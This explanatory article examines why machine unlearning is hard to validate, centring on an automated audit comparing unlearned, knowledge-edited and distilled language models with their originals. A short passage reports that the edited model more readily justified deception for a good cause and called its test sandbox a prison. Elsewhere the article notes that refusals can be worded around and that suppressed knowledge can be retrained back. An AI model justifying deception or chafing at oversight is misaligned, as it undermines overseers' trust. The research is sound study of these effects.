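# Why machine unlearning is hard to validate: what automated comparisons detect after unlearning, knowledge editing and reasoning distillation

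## What do unlearning, knowledge editing and reasoning distillation change in a model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, a chosen piece of knowledge but keeps the rest of what it learned. The chosen knowledge might be a person's phone number or the text of a novel. Researchers have published many methods for doing this but have not agreed on how to check that a method worked. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the available checks, describes a case in which a model could pass one check and fail another.

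*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, May 2026) describes an automated audit that compared three modified language models with their originals. One model had undergone unlearning, one knowledge editing and one reasoning distillation. These methods are all interventions, meaning deliberate changes to an already trained model.

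### How a model stores what it learned

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It does this using a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. The training program runs the model on real text and adjusts every weight slightly to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The Eiffel Tower is in", though nobody wrote that fact into a particular place in the weights.

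A language model is too small to store most of its training text word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. From experiments on much smaller models, they estimate that each weight can hold about 3.6 bits of memorised material. If that figure applies to the larger model, it has room for roughly a two-thousandth of its training text and must rely on general patterns for the rest. Even so, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce nearly the whole first Harry Potter book from its opening few words, although most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books.

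*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that a single fact is spread over many of a model's weights, and each of those weights is also used for much else, so a change meant for one fact can damage another. Deleting a fact from a model is therefore harder than deleting it from a database, where it has its own row that can be erased.

Researchers know only roughly where a model stores a fact. According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), recall of a fact depends disproportionately on a few components in the model's middle layers. In an ordinary model, nobody knows the exact weights that hold a fact, so there is nothing to check such estimates against. In *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues solved this by training personal details of invented people into weights they had picked at random beforehand. They then ran three unlearning methods and scored each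 weight by how strongly the method had altered it. For email addresses in the smaller of their two models, even the best method did barely better than chance: a weight that held the data outscored one that did not in 51.5 of every 100 random pairings. Yet that method stopped the model from giving out the addresses almost as well as a procedure that had been given the correct locations.

### The three interventions

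The unlearning case in the audit is based on *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which used Meta's Llama 2. Given the opening "When Harry went back to class, he saw that his best friends," the original model continues with Ron and Hermione. After unlearning, the friends are Sarah and Emily. Eldan and Russinovich replaced the books' names and invented terms with generic ones, recorded how the model continued the altered passages, and trained it to continue the real passages in the same generic way. To get more generic continuations, they also trained a copy of the model further on the books and steered away from the words that this made more likely.

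Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a chosen factual question. Pope and colleagues made ten such edits to a Llama 3 model. One was meant to make the model answer "Tirana" when asked which city Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, lived in when he died. This answer is deliberately false. Such edits are used to test whether editing works and what else it changes in the model.

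*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, an editing method that treats one block of weights as a store of keys and values. The subject's name is the key, and the recalled fact is the value. ROME computes a small change to that block so that the old key brings up a new value. The effect is oddly narrow. In the paper's example, teaching a model a new landmark for Seattle doesn't change what it produces when the question starts from the Space Needle, so a full correction takes two edits. Unlearning can work in much the same way as editing. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes a common method that first looks for the weights behind a fact, then alters them either to install a new answer or to suppress the old one.

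Reasoning distillation, by contrast, has no single fact as its target. A stronger model, the teacher, writes out solutions step by step, and developers train another model, the student, on those texts. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the standard procedure. When asked for 17 times 24, a model that used to give a number straight away will, after distillation, tend to work out 340 and 68 first and then add them. The student in the audit is a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its developers trained it on 800,000 examples, going through the full set two or three times.

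A student model seems to learn largely the teacher's way of working. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), students trained only on solutions that ended in wrong answers stayed competitive on mathematics tests with students trained on solutions that ended in correct ones.

### Two promises and two kinds of test

Unlearning is meant to remove the target knowledge and leave everything else in the model unchanged. Either goal is easy to achieve without the other. For example, replacing all of a model's weights with random numbers removes its knowledge of Harry Potter but also its ability to use English, while leaving the weights as they are preserves both.

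Researchers use target prompts, which concern the knowledge developers wanted to remove or change, to test whether the intervention worked, and unrelated prompts to test whether everything else was preserved. A change outside the intended target is a side effect. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its criterion for success. A model passes only if little of the target knowledge remains, its useful abilities hold up and its other behaviour has changed little. Each condition has a limit fixed in advance, so a very good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another.

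Eldan and Russinovich tested both promises. For preservation, they used seven common benchmarks, and the largest drop was 0.023, from 0.439 to 0.416. This is some evidence that the model kept its abilities, but benchmark scores only count right answers, and a model's writing can change considerably without lowering them.

Pope and colleagues wanted to fill this gap by comparing freely written answers. Their prompts included questions such as what happens to a person who eats watermelon seeds, and statements about kindness that the model could agree or disagree with. A clean result on these prompts is evidence of few side effects, but because none of them asked about Harry Potter, it is not evidence of whether the knowledge of Harry Potter is gone.

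### Suppression and removal

Even a perfect result on target prompts does not distinguish removal from suppression. If a model answers every question about Hogwarts as though the books did not exist, the knowledge may be absent from its weights (removal), or it may still be there but not appear in ordinary answers (suppression).

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines what it means to remove a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The fact is removed if someone examining the weights could not tell whether the model came from a world where the training texts said 1948 or one where they said 1949. The tested methods fell far short of this standard. Deeb and Roger retrained the unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on others that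 could not be guessed from the first set. For facts from the model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of the level that the original model reached after the same retraining.

Unlearning is usually judged against a retrained reference model, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted data and so cannot have memorised it. Unlearning aims to imitate the result of retraining with far less computation. Llama 2 took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train, whereas the Harry Potter unlearning took about one.

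In a relearning test, the tester trains the model a little further on the removed material and measures how fast the knowledge returns. A quick return suggests that the knowledge was never removed. Deeb and Roger point out, however, that the number of training steps alone cannot separate knowledge the test uncovered from knowledge it taught afresh. A reference model retrained without the material provides a baseline, because it has to learn the material for the first time. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind. Models treated with several common unlearning methods recovered the knowledge rapidly. Recovery was slower with the paper's own method, but that method still did not match retraining.

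In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used models small enough that training a reference model was practical. They trained one model on English and Korean, and the reference on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference's outputs on both Korean and English text, until the difference was close to zero. Its outputs suggested that it had lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 more steps, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the reference learned it. Two models can therefore produce nearly identical outputs on target prompts while one of them still holds the knowledge.

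How much it matters whether knowledge is removed or only suppressed depends on why somebody wanted it out. For private data, the European Union's data protection law gives people a right to erasure, and a phone number that resurfaces after a little retraining is hard to describe as erased. For copyright, Cooper and colleagues note that a model that has memorised a book could be an infringing copy under American law even if there is no practical way to get the text out, and that courts can order infringing material destroyed. Suppression looks weakest to cautious developers when the knowledge could help someone build weapons, because they must reckon with people who are trying to get it back. Developers already train models to refuse such requests, but users find wordings that get past the refusals, and unlearning was supposed to be the stronger protection.

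### How AUC measures a difference between two models

To decide whether an intervention has changed a model's writing, the audit measures how well a judge, another language model, can tell the original and changed models' texts apart. The judge receives a written description of how the two models supposedly differ, then one text at a time with the source hidden, and scores from 0 to 100 how well each text fits the original model. The audit summarizes these scores with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the original model scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the changed one, with a tie counted as half.

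Five texts from the changed model might score 65, 50, 45, 40 and 30, and five from the original might score 80, 70, 60, 55 and 40. Pairing each text from one model with each text from the other gives 25 pairs.

| Score of the original model's text | Changed model's texts with a lower score | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65, 50, 45, 40, 30 | 5 |
| 70 | 65, 50, 45, 40, 30 | 5 |
| 60 | 50, 45, 40, 30 | 4 |
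| 55 | 50, 45, 40, 30 | 4 |
| 40 | 30 (and a tie with 40) | 1.5 |

The original wins 19.5 pairs out of 25, so the AUC is 0.78. Perfect separation would give an AUC of 1, and random scoring would give around 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues' result for weights, 51.5 pairings in 100, is an AUC of 0.515. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge that rarely gives high scores can still have a high AUC. Ten texts are far too few to trust the result, because an AUC this high would occur by chance about one time in ten if there were no real difference. The audit used between 120 and 400 texts for each description it tested on the three interventions.

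The ten edited facts are a tiny part of what the model knows, and hardly any of the audit's prompts had to do with them. Even so, on the statements about personality and values, the judge could use an average of 41 out of 135 written descriptions to tell the edited model from its original better than chance. The Harry Potter model had lost, or at least stopped showing, its knowledge of an entire fictional world. Yet on the same statements, none of the descriptions let the judge tell that model from its original better than chance, even with twice as many texts per description.

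## What did the audit of the three interventions find?

A separate language model, GPT-5, wrote the descriptions that the judge worked from. Pope and colleagues gave it a batch of answers from each of two unnamed models, without telling it which intervention it was looking at, and asked it to describe the difference. They call each description a hypothesis. They collected 200 hypotheses for each pair of models, tested every one on fresh texts and ran the whole procedure three times, at a cost of about nine cents per hypothesis.

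### From prompts to validated hypotheses

The prompts came from three existing prompt banks. Persona covers 135 traits that an AI model might show, with 1,000 statements for each. The model has to say whether it would make each statement, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect" for agreeableness. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds (nothing harmful). BOLD, from Amazon, has 23,679 sentence openings for the model to finish, such as "Many even attribute Christianity for being". They come from Wikipedia articles on professions, gender, race, religion and politics.

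Pope and colleagues divided each bank into groups of related prompts, which they call contexts. They used Persona's 135 traits as its contexts and used software to sort BOLD into 50 contexts and TruthfulQA into 15. Both models in a pair then answered the prompts in at most 112 tokens, about 80 words. The distilled model could first write up to 196 tokens of reasoning, which Pope and colleagues removed before the comparison.

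Each context yielded one hypothesis. For neuroticism, one of the Persona traits, GPT-5 received 20 answers from the edited model and 20 from the original, with instructions to describe differences in content more than in style, in at most 100 words. It wrote, roughly, that the original told sympathetic first-person stories about distress, while the edited model answered like a clinician, with diagnoses and named questionnaires. The judge, a cheaper model from the Qwen family, then used this hypothesis to score 200 new texts, 100 from each model, with an AUC of 0.729. On texts from other contexts, the same hypothesis had an AUC of 0.607, so the clinical tone also appeared outside statements about neuroticism.

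An AUC above 0.5 can occur by chance. The Mann–Whitney test gives a p-value, which is the probability of an AUC at least as high as the one observed if the judge's scores were unrelated to which model wrote the text. Pope and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only AUCs above 0.5. If GPT-5 gets the two models the wrong way round, the AUC will tend to fall below 0.5, and the hypothesis will fail even if it separates the texts well.

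With 135 hypotheses and the usual cutoff of 0.05, about seven would pass by luck even if the two models were identical. The audit guards against this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks a bank's p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own limit:

limit for rank *i* = 0.05 × *i* / (number of hypotheses)

On Persona, the limit is about 0.0004 for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second smallest, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is below its limit, then accepts its hypothesis and every hypothesis with a smaller p-value. On average, no more than 5% of these validated hypotheses should be flukes.

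A weak hypothesis therefore passes more easily when many others pass too. For the distilled model, 108 Persona hypotheses passed, so the weakest of them needed a p-value of only about 0.04. If the unlearned model had differed from its original in a single context, that one hypothesis would have needed a p-value below 0.0004. Counts of validated hypotheses therefore exaggerate the gap between a pair of models with many differences and a pair with few.

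Another part of the procedure narrows that gap. Without guidance, GPT-5 tends to describe the most obvious difference repeatedly, so once enough hypotheses had provisionally passed, the software summarized their themes and told GPT-5 to look for something else. This made later hypotheses harder to validate. Pope and colleagues switched this instruction off in a side experiment on Persona, using a different judge. The number of validated hypotheses rose from 117 to 124 for the distilled model and from 9 to 18 for the edited one. The unlearned model never had enough validated Persona hypotheses to trigger the instruction.

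### A test with planted personas

Pope and colleagues also checked that the procedure could find differences they had planted. They compared two copies of the same Gemini model, one of which was told to answer as a person with a certain trait, such as an interest in music, conservative politics or narcissism, and not to mention the instructions. They did this for 36 traits, one at a time. The prompts came from the Persona statements for the same 36 traits, so for any planted trait, 35 of the contexts were about something else.

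In one case, the altered copy had to answer as a Hindu. Given the statement that same-sex attraction is natural, it talked about the Vedas and dharma, while the ordinary copy cited current science. GPT-5 correctly described the altered copy as answering through a Hindu lens.

An average of about 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed validation, with a mean AUC of 0.94, although the judge scored only 80 texts for each. The procedure recovered the planted persona in every run. Another Gemini model decided whether a hypothesis had named the right trait. Two of the researchers checked 60 of its decisions and agreed with 83% and 77% of them, about as often as they agreed with each other (77%).

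However, the hypotheses named some traits far more often than others. They named a planted wish to influence the world in 88% of the contexts about other traits, but support for gun rights in 46% and opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%. Pope and colleagues think Gemini was reluctant to play an opponent of LGBTQ rights at all. They think it did play a supporter of gun rights, but that this showed only when a prompt came near the subject. When the prompts were about the planted trait itself, the hypotheses named it more than 99% of the time.

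This is good evidence that the audit catches a change that affects most of what a model writes, but much weaker evidence that it catches narrow changes. The average AUC of 0.94 is far above the average for any of the three real interventions. Knowledge of Harry Potter is also more like an opinion on guns than a wish to influence the world, because it rarely comes up unless somebody raises the subject.

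### The results

The table gives averages over the three runs. The AUC columns cover validated hypotheses only.

| Intervention | Prompt bank | Hypotheses tested | Validated | Mean AUC, own context | Mean AUC, other contexts | Lowest validated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 | 0.686 | 0.593 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 | 0.636 | 0.610 |
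| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 | 0.661 | 0.618 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41.0 | 0.626 | 0.571 | 0.586 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 | 0.577 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 | 0.595 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | none | none | none |
| | BOLD | 50 | 10.0 | 0.588 | 0.551 | 0.569 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.67 | 0.578 | 0.536 | 0.570 |

(The running text of the paper swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA counts. The table has to be right, since 25 hypotheses cannot pass out of 15.)

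The AUC columns leave out every hypothesis that failed, so they make the unlearned model look easier to recognise than it was. Over all hypotheses for that model, the mean AUC was 0.50 on Persona and 0.47 on TruthfulQA.

The Persona figure is what guessing would give. The TruthfulQA figure is a little strange, because the judge scored 400 texts for each hypothesis, and with that many texts, chance would rarely lower the average of 15 hypotheses to 0.47. Pope and colleagues mention that on TruthfulQA, GPT-5 sometimes described the two models' kinds of error in wording that left the direction unclear or reversed it. The one-sided test may have discarded a small real difference.

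On TruthfulQA, an average of 0.67 hypotheses were validated per run over three runs. Given the spread that Pope and colleagues report, two hypotheses must have passed in one run and none in the other two. This is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because even with two identical models, the correction would let at least one hypothesis through in about one run out of twenty.

On BOLD, by contrast, 10 of the 50 hypotheses held up, well beyond what chance would produce, and the count was similar from run to run. The unlearned model completed BOLD's sentences more vaguely and less accurately than the original model did. The differences were slight, with a highest AUC of 0.644, and none of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter.

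### How Pope and colleagues read the near-null result

Pope and colleagues take the zero on Persona as a sign that unlearning avoided large side effects on the model's values and personality, as its designers intended. They take the BOLD result as a mild side effect on factual writing. Both readings are reasonable, and they concern only side effects.

They also cite the finding of zero differences for the unlearned model as evidence that the audit does not report false differences. This would be good evidence only if someone had known beforehand that there were no differences to find, and nobody did. Comparing a model with an unmodified copy of itself would be a better test. Still, the statistical correction is reason enough to believe that false alarms are rare, even without the result from the unlearned model.

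The harder problem is interpreting a lack of validated hypotheses. Pope and colleagues write that these will be scarce when changes are "small or misaligned with a prompt bank." A low count therefore doesn't distinguish a model that has barely changed from one that has changed somewhere the prompts didn't reach.

### How firm is the ranking?

Pope and colleagues rank the interventions by how much they changed the model, with distillation first, editing second and unlearning last. Only unlearning keeps the same rank on all three banks. Distillation leads editing on Persona (80% of hypotheses validated against 30%), the two tie on TruthfulQA, and editing leads on BOLD (75% against 51%). Persona supplies 135 of the 200 hypotheses, so it largely determines any total. Part of editing's lead on BOLD may come from having more texts per hypothesis (200 against 120). Unlearning's last place is more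 convincing because the unlearned model had the most texts.

The rows also count different things. Distillation was meant to change how the model answers questions in general, so almost any prompt will show the intended effect along with side effects. Editing was meant to change ten facts and unlearning one fictional world, and the prompts barely covered either. The unlearning row therefore counts almost only side effects, while the distillation row also includes intended changes, so a high count there is not evidence of a problem with distillation.

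Anyone who repeated the audit on the same models would very probably get the same table, because the results barely varied between runs. The average AUC was 0.592, 0.589 and 0.594 in the three runs. Pope and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in AUC across all 1,800 hypotheses (200 for each of three interventions in each run) came from each source. The intervention accounted for 36.6%, the prompt bank for 0.8% and the run for 0.02%. The remaining 62.6% came from differences between individual hypotheses and from noise.

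The choice of prompts mattered a good deal more than the 0.8% for the prompt bank suggests. The calculation gives each bank one fixed effect that applies to all three interventions. But a much smaller share of the edited model's hypotheses passed on Persona than on BOLD, and the reverse was true for the distilled model. These opposite differences largely cancel out in the average and end up in the unexplained 62.6%.

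The 36.6% for the intervention needs even more care. Every run used the same six models, three originals and three changed versions, with only one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) for each intervention. The runs therefore can't show how much of the 36.6% is due to unlearning as a method and how much is due to the one unlearned model that Pope and colleagues tested. Repeating the runs on the same models can give very consistent results without establishing that they hold for other models changed in the same way.

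### How much intervention did each model receive?

Microsoft, which released the Harry Potter model, says its training took 120 steps and used 4 million tokens of text. The figures in *DeepSeek-R1* imply that the distilled model trained on two to three thousand times as much text as the unlearned one. It made two or three passes through about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens per pass. We would therefore expect the distilled model to have changed more.

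Editing does not fit on this scale, because ROME computes each change to the weights for a single fact instead of training on a large body of text. Without a common unit, we cannot say whether ten edits are a bigger dose than 120 steps of training. One possible unit is how far the next-token probabilities moved on ordinary text, but Pope and colleagues do not report this for the three pairs.

The amount of unlearning training also matters within a single method. Eldan and Russinovich tracked the probability that their model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" during unlearning. It was 22% at the start, 18% after 60 steps, 8% after 80 and practically zero after 120. If they had stopped at 60 steps or continued to 1,000, the audit would have tested a different model under the same name, possibly with a different number of side effects.

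### Three different starting points

The three pairs also began from different models: Llama 3.1 for distillation, Llama 3 for editing and Llama 2 for unlearning. These models differed in more than version number. Developers usually release a model like Llama as a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat version, which has had further training to answer questions as a helpful assistant.

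DeepSeek started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. About 200,000 of the training examples were unrelated to reasoning and covered writing, factual questions, translation and what the developers call "self-cognition," which presumably means questions about what the model is. So the same training that taught the model to reason step by step also turned it into an assistant. Persona's questions cover opinions, feelings and ambitions, where an assistant and a base model would likely differ. An unknown share of the 108 validated hypotheses may therefore have little to do with reasoning.

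It's less clear which original the audit compared with the unlearned Harry Potter model. Pope and colleagues describe it as "a base model Llama2-7B," but they also use "base model" for any model before an intervention. Eldan and Russinovich say they made the Harry Potter model from the chat version, and Microsoft says the same. If the audit had compared it with the true base version, the comparison would have mixed the effects of unlearning and chat training.

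This probably did not happen. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on about 80 million words of existing text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point, was 9.9 for the base version and 13.9 for the chat version. Nearly doubling the base model's size lowered perplexity only to 8.8. The paper also found 26 recognisable kinds of wording that one version predicted clearly better than the other, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements.

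That study tested how well the models predict other people's text, so it is indirect evidence about what they write themselves. The audit's own results are more direct evidence. In the distillation pair, the original model often wrote as if it were human, with anecdotes and firm opinions, while the changed model identified itself as an AI. If the audit had compared a base version of Llama 2 with a chat-trained model, it should have found a similar difference, and it is hard to see how all 135 Persona hypotheses could have failed. The original Llama 2 also sometimes corrected a false premise or declined to answer on BOLD, which is typical of a chat model.

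So the original was almost certainly the chat version, and the near-null result is not an artefact of a mismatched pair. But this means the ranking has another uncontrolled difference. The unlearned model was already an assistant before unlearning and remained one, while the distilled model became one during distillation.

### The missing Harry Potter prompts

A similar comparison shows how easily automated methods can miss a known change when the models aren't given the right prompts. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. They gave 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to both this model and the original, then applied two automated methods for finding differences. One of these methods, like the audit, used a language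 model to describe the differences.

Neither method found the assumption. Both reported that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but a side effect of the training. The researchers later found that the model had never voiced the assumption in its answers. Only a few prompts gave it an occasion to do so, and even on those the assumption appeared rarely and inconsistently. A reader unaware of the planted change would have concluded that the training had only made Gemma terser. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation covers only the differences a method finds, so it cannot measure how many real ones go undetected.

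The gap in the audit would have been easy to fill. The unlearned model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with a talking cat and a dragon instead of Ron and Hermione. One context of such prompts would very likely have produced a validated hypothesis with a high AUC, and the unlearning row would no longer have been so strikingly close to zero. However, the new result would have reflected the intended change rather than a side effect, and it would not have shown whether the knowledge had been removed or only suppressed.

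### From three checkpoints to three methods

The result is solid for the particular models that Pope and colleagues tested. On prompts unrelated to Harry Potter, the unlearned Llama 2 was much harder to tell from its original than the edited Llama 3 or the distilled Llama 3.1 was from its own. This held on every bank and in every run, with more texts per hypothesis for the unlearned model than for the others. Someone deciding whether to use this exact unlearned model has less reason to worry about its personality but does have reason to check its facts.

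The audit tested only one of many unlearning methods, so it doesn't show that unlearning generally has fewer side effects than knowledge editing. Eldan and Russinovich designed their method to avoid collateral damage. They rejected the simpler approach of penalising the model for predicting the books correctly, partly because a sentence like "Hello. My name is Harry" would teach it to forget what "my name is" means. An unlearning method without such precautions might have produced many more side effects, and one ROME edit instead of ten might have produced far fewer.

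A fair comparison of the methods would start from a single original model and apply several unlearning methods and several editing methods to the same facts, each at more than one strength. Researchers could then compare side effects among models that had changed equally on the target prompts. Without that comparison, the safest explanation of the ranking is that the three models had undergone very different amounts and kinds of change.

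## Why are edits and distilled reasoning easy to detect?

The audit detected changes to ten obscure facts because pieces of the new answers appeared in responses to prompts about other subjects, which such edits should barely affect. This may happen because of how ROME, the editing method, changes a model's weights.

### How ROME writes a fact into a model

A language model processes text in layers, each with two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then works on each token separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, to find which parts recall them. The researchers scrambled the subject's name in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They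 then restored the model's original internal values one at a time. Restoring a single middle layer's values at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points, and the feed-forward blocks seemed to matter most at that position.

ROME therefore edits one feed-forward block in a middle layer. A matrix W in that block turns the subject's key, k, into the recalled value, Wk. The key and the value are both lists of numbers.

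Take the edit that moved the theatre director Abel Seyler to Tirana. The software first runs the model on his name after 50 short random openings and averages the resulting keys. This average, kₑ, should work however a sentence begins. Next, the software searches for a value, vₑ, that would make the model answer "Tirana". The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Abel Seyler is a", so that he remains a theatre director with a new last address. Finally, the software changes W so that kₑ returns vₑ:

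Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

Here Ŵ is the new matrix, and C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Λ is the gap between the wanted value and the value the old matrix returns, scaled so that the new matrix returns exactly the wanted value. The change is rank-one, meaning that it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

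Many other changes to W would also produce "Tirana". This one disturbs the values of ordinary keys least, in total squared error, and that is ROME's main protection for everything else the model knows. But the least possible disturbance is rarely zero. For any other key k, the formula works out to:

Ŵk = Wk + r(vₑ − Wkₑ), where r = (kₑᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The number r measures how much the other key overlaps with Seyler's. For Seyler himself, r is 1, and the edit pushes the model towards "Tirana" at full strength. For a name with r = 0.1, the push is a tenth as strong, and for a name with no overlap, there is no push. So whatever leaks from an edit to other names is a weaker copy of the edit's content.

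In ROME's original tests, edits appeared to have little effect on similar subjects. GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer for those subjects in 75.4% of cases after an edit, compared with 78.1% before. But the tests used a fresh copy of the model for each edit and checked only its answers to set questions.

### Ten edits and their spillover

Pope and colleagues made their ten edits one after another in the same model. The locality score in the table measures how much the model's answers about similar subjects stayed the same, with 1 meaning no change.

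| Edited fact | New answer | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Farnaby's date of death | 1815 | 1.000 |
| Jane Seymour's father | Henry Seymour | 1.000 |
| Joan Standing's date of death | 16 May 2008 | 0.667 |
| City where Abel Seyler lived when he died | Tirana | 1.000 |
| Year the Kh-58, a Soviet missile, entered service | 1980 | 1.000 |
| Gar Forman's university | Brown University | 1.000 |
| Bushra al-Assad's mother | Reba al-Assad | 0.500 |
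| Place where Mohammad Naseem lived when he died | Tajikistan | 0.667 |
| Year the N15X class of locomotives entered service | 1990 | 0.600 |
| Rose Ann Scamardella's university | Columbia University | 0.600 |

The editing went well by the usual measures. Accuracy on the edited questions rose from 0.358 to 0.983, and accuracy on reworded versions rose by the same amount. The starting figure is well above zero, presumably because each matching token earns partial credit. Average locality was 0.803. Accuracy on questions that needed a further step of reasoning from the new fact rose only from 0.571 to 0.592, so the model could state the new answers but was little better at using them.

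The freely written texts looked stranger. Given one group of BOLD's sentence openings about entertainers, the original model wrote about film roles and career dates, some of them wrong. The edited model described the same people as exiles, political prisoners and winners of human-rights awards, often with a connection to Albania or the USSR. Using GPT-5's description of this difference, the judge separated the two models' texts with an AUC of 0.877. In another group, the edited model invented a free-expression award in Prague and wrote that the television interviewer Charlie Rose addressed dictators.

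GPT-5's summary of the first run lists this political theme for 15 of the 50 BOLD contexts and 11 of the 15 TruthfulQA contexts, but for only 4 of the 135 Persona contexts.

Tirana is the capital of Albania, and Tajikistan was a Soviet republic. Pope and colleagues take the match as a sign of spillover from the edits, and it is hard to see why else an actor's biography would mention Albania. The spillover extended beyond the edited words to Belarus and human rights, which no edit mentioned. A value that makes "Tirana" more likely probably makes related words more likely too.

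The Tirana edit had a perfect locality score. Locality tests use fixed questions about similar subjects, so they can't detect Albania turning up in a sentence about an actor. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* had already noted that accuracy on unrelated facts is a poor measure of damage from such edits, because an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects. In the audit, the edit affected subjects that were not closely related.

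The edits may affect prompts about entertainers because eight of the ten edited subjects are people, and ROME takes its key from the end of the subject's name. Other people's names may have keys that overlap with the edited ones, which would give them a larger r. Pope and colleagues did not measure this, but it fits their finding that the description of the entertainers had an AUC of only 0.555 on BOLD prompts outside that group.

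On Persona, the edited model instead turned prompts into questionnaires, with rating scales, true-or-false items and scoring instructions. GPT-5's summary lists this for 32 contexts. Pope and colleagues suggest that this came from the question format of the edits. That explanation is less convincing than the Albanian connection, because the edits were short factual questions without rating scales, whereas Persona's own wording ("Is the following statement something you would say?") already resembles a survey. A slightly damaged model might just be more likely to produce whatever kind of text its prompt resembles. The same summary lists more loops, contradictions and non sequiturs in the edited model, which suggests some general damage.

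The usual way of scoring Persona misses nearly all of this because it compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer. Albania and rating scales come up later, after the model has agreed or disagreed. The scores moved by only about 0.015 on average across the 135 traits.

Pope and colleagues also report a more worrying drift. The edited model more often described a sandbox (a restricted environment for testing AI systems) as a prison, and it more readily justified deception for a good cause. The evidence is thin. The two hypotheses had AUCs of 0.584 and 0.583, about as low as a validated hypothesis's AUC could be. Each also combines several claims, and a hypothesis can pass even if the judge found only one of them useful.

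### Damage from repeated edits

Each ROME edit adds another rank-one change to the same matrix, so ten edits may each slightly shift the matrix's output on an unrelated prompt, in different directions. ROME also estimates C only once, from ordinary text, so it doesn't specifically protect earlier edits from later ones.

Repeated editing used to have a more dramatic effect. In a long series of ROME edits, a single edit could suddenly wreck the model, leaving it repeating one word. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced these collapses to a discrepancy between the published formula and the published code. The formula uses the averaged key kₑ throughout, but in two places, one of them in the denominator, the code used the key from the bare prompt without the random openings. When both keys in the denominator are the same, the denominator is a kind of squared length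 and stays safely above zero. When the keys differ, it can come close to zero, and dividing by it then changes the weights enormously.

Gupta and colleagues corrected the ROME code and made 5,000 edits in sequence to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. After the last edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98% of the edited facts, compared with 62% with the original code. The correction did not stop the slower damage. When each edit went into a fresh copy of the model, the true answer still had the higher probability for about 81% of similar subjects, but this fell to about 60% after 5,000 edits in one copy. Gupta and colleagues regard this gradual decline as an inherent limitation of ROME.

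MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods by the edited models' perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better. In GPT-2 XL, one ROME edit raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, whereas 1,000 MEMIT edits raised it only to 17.9. In a Llama 3.2 model, one ROME edit raised perplexity only from 9.46 to 9.59, and 1,000 MEMIT edits raised it to 10.78. How much a newer method helps therefore depends on the model as well as the number of edits.

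Pope and colleagues cite the original ROME, not the corrected version, but their edited model had clearly not collapsed. A judge could recognise a model that repeats one word almost every time, but on Persona the judge did only a little better than chance with the edited model. The audit evidently detected much milder damage than collapse.

### Reversing edits with one mask

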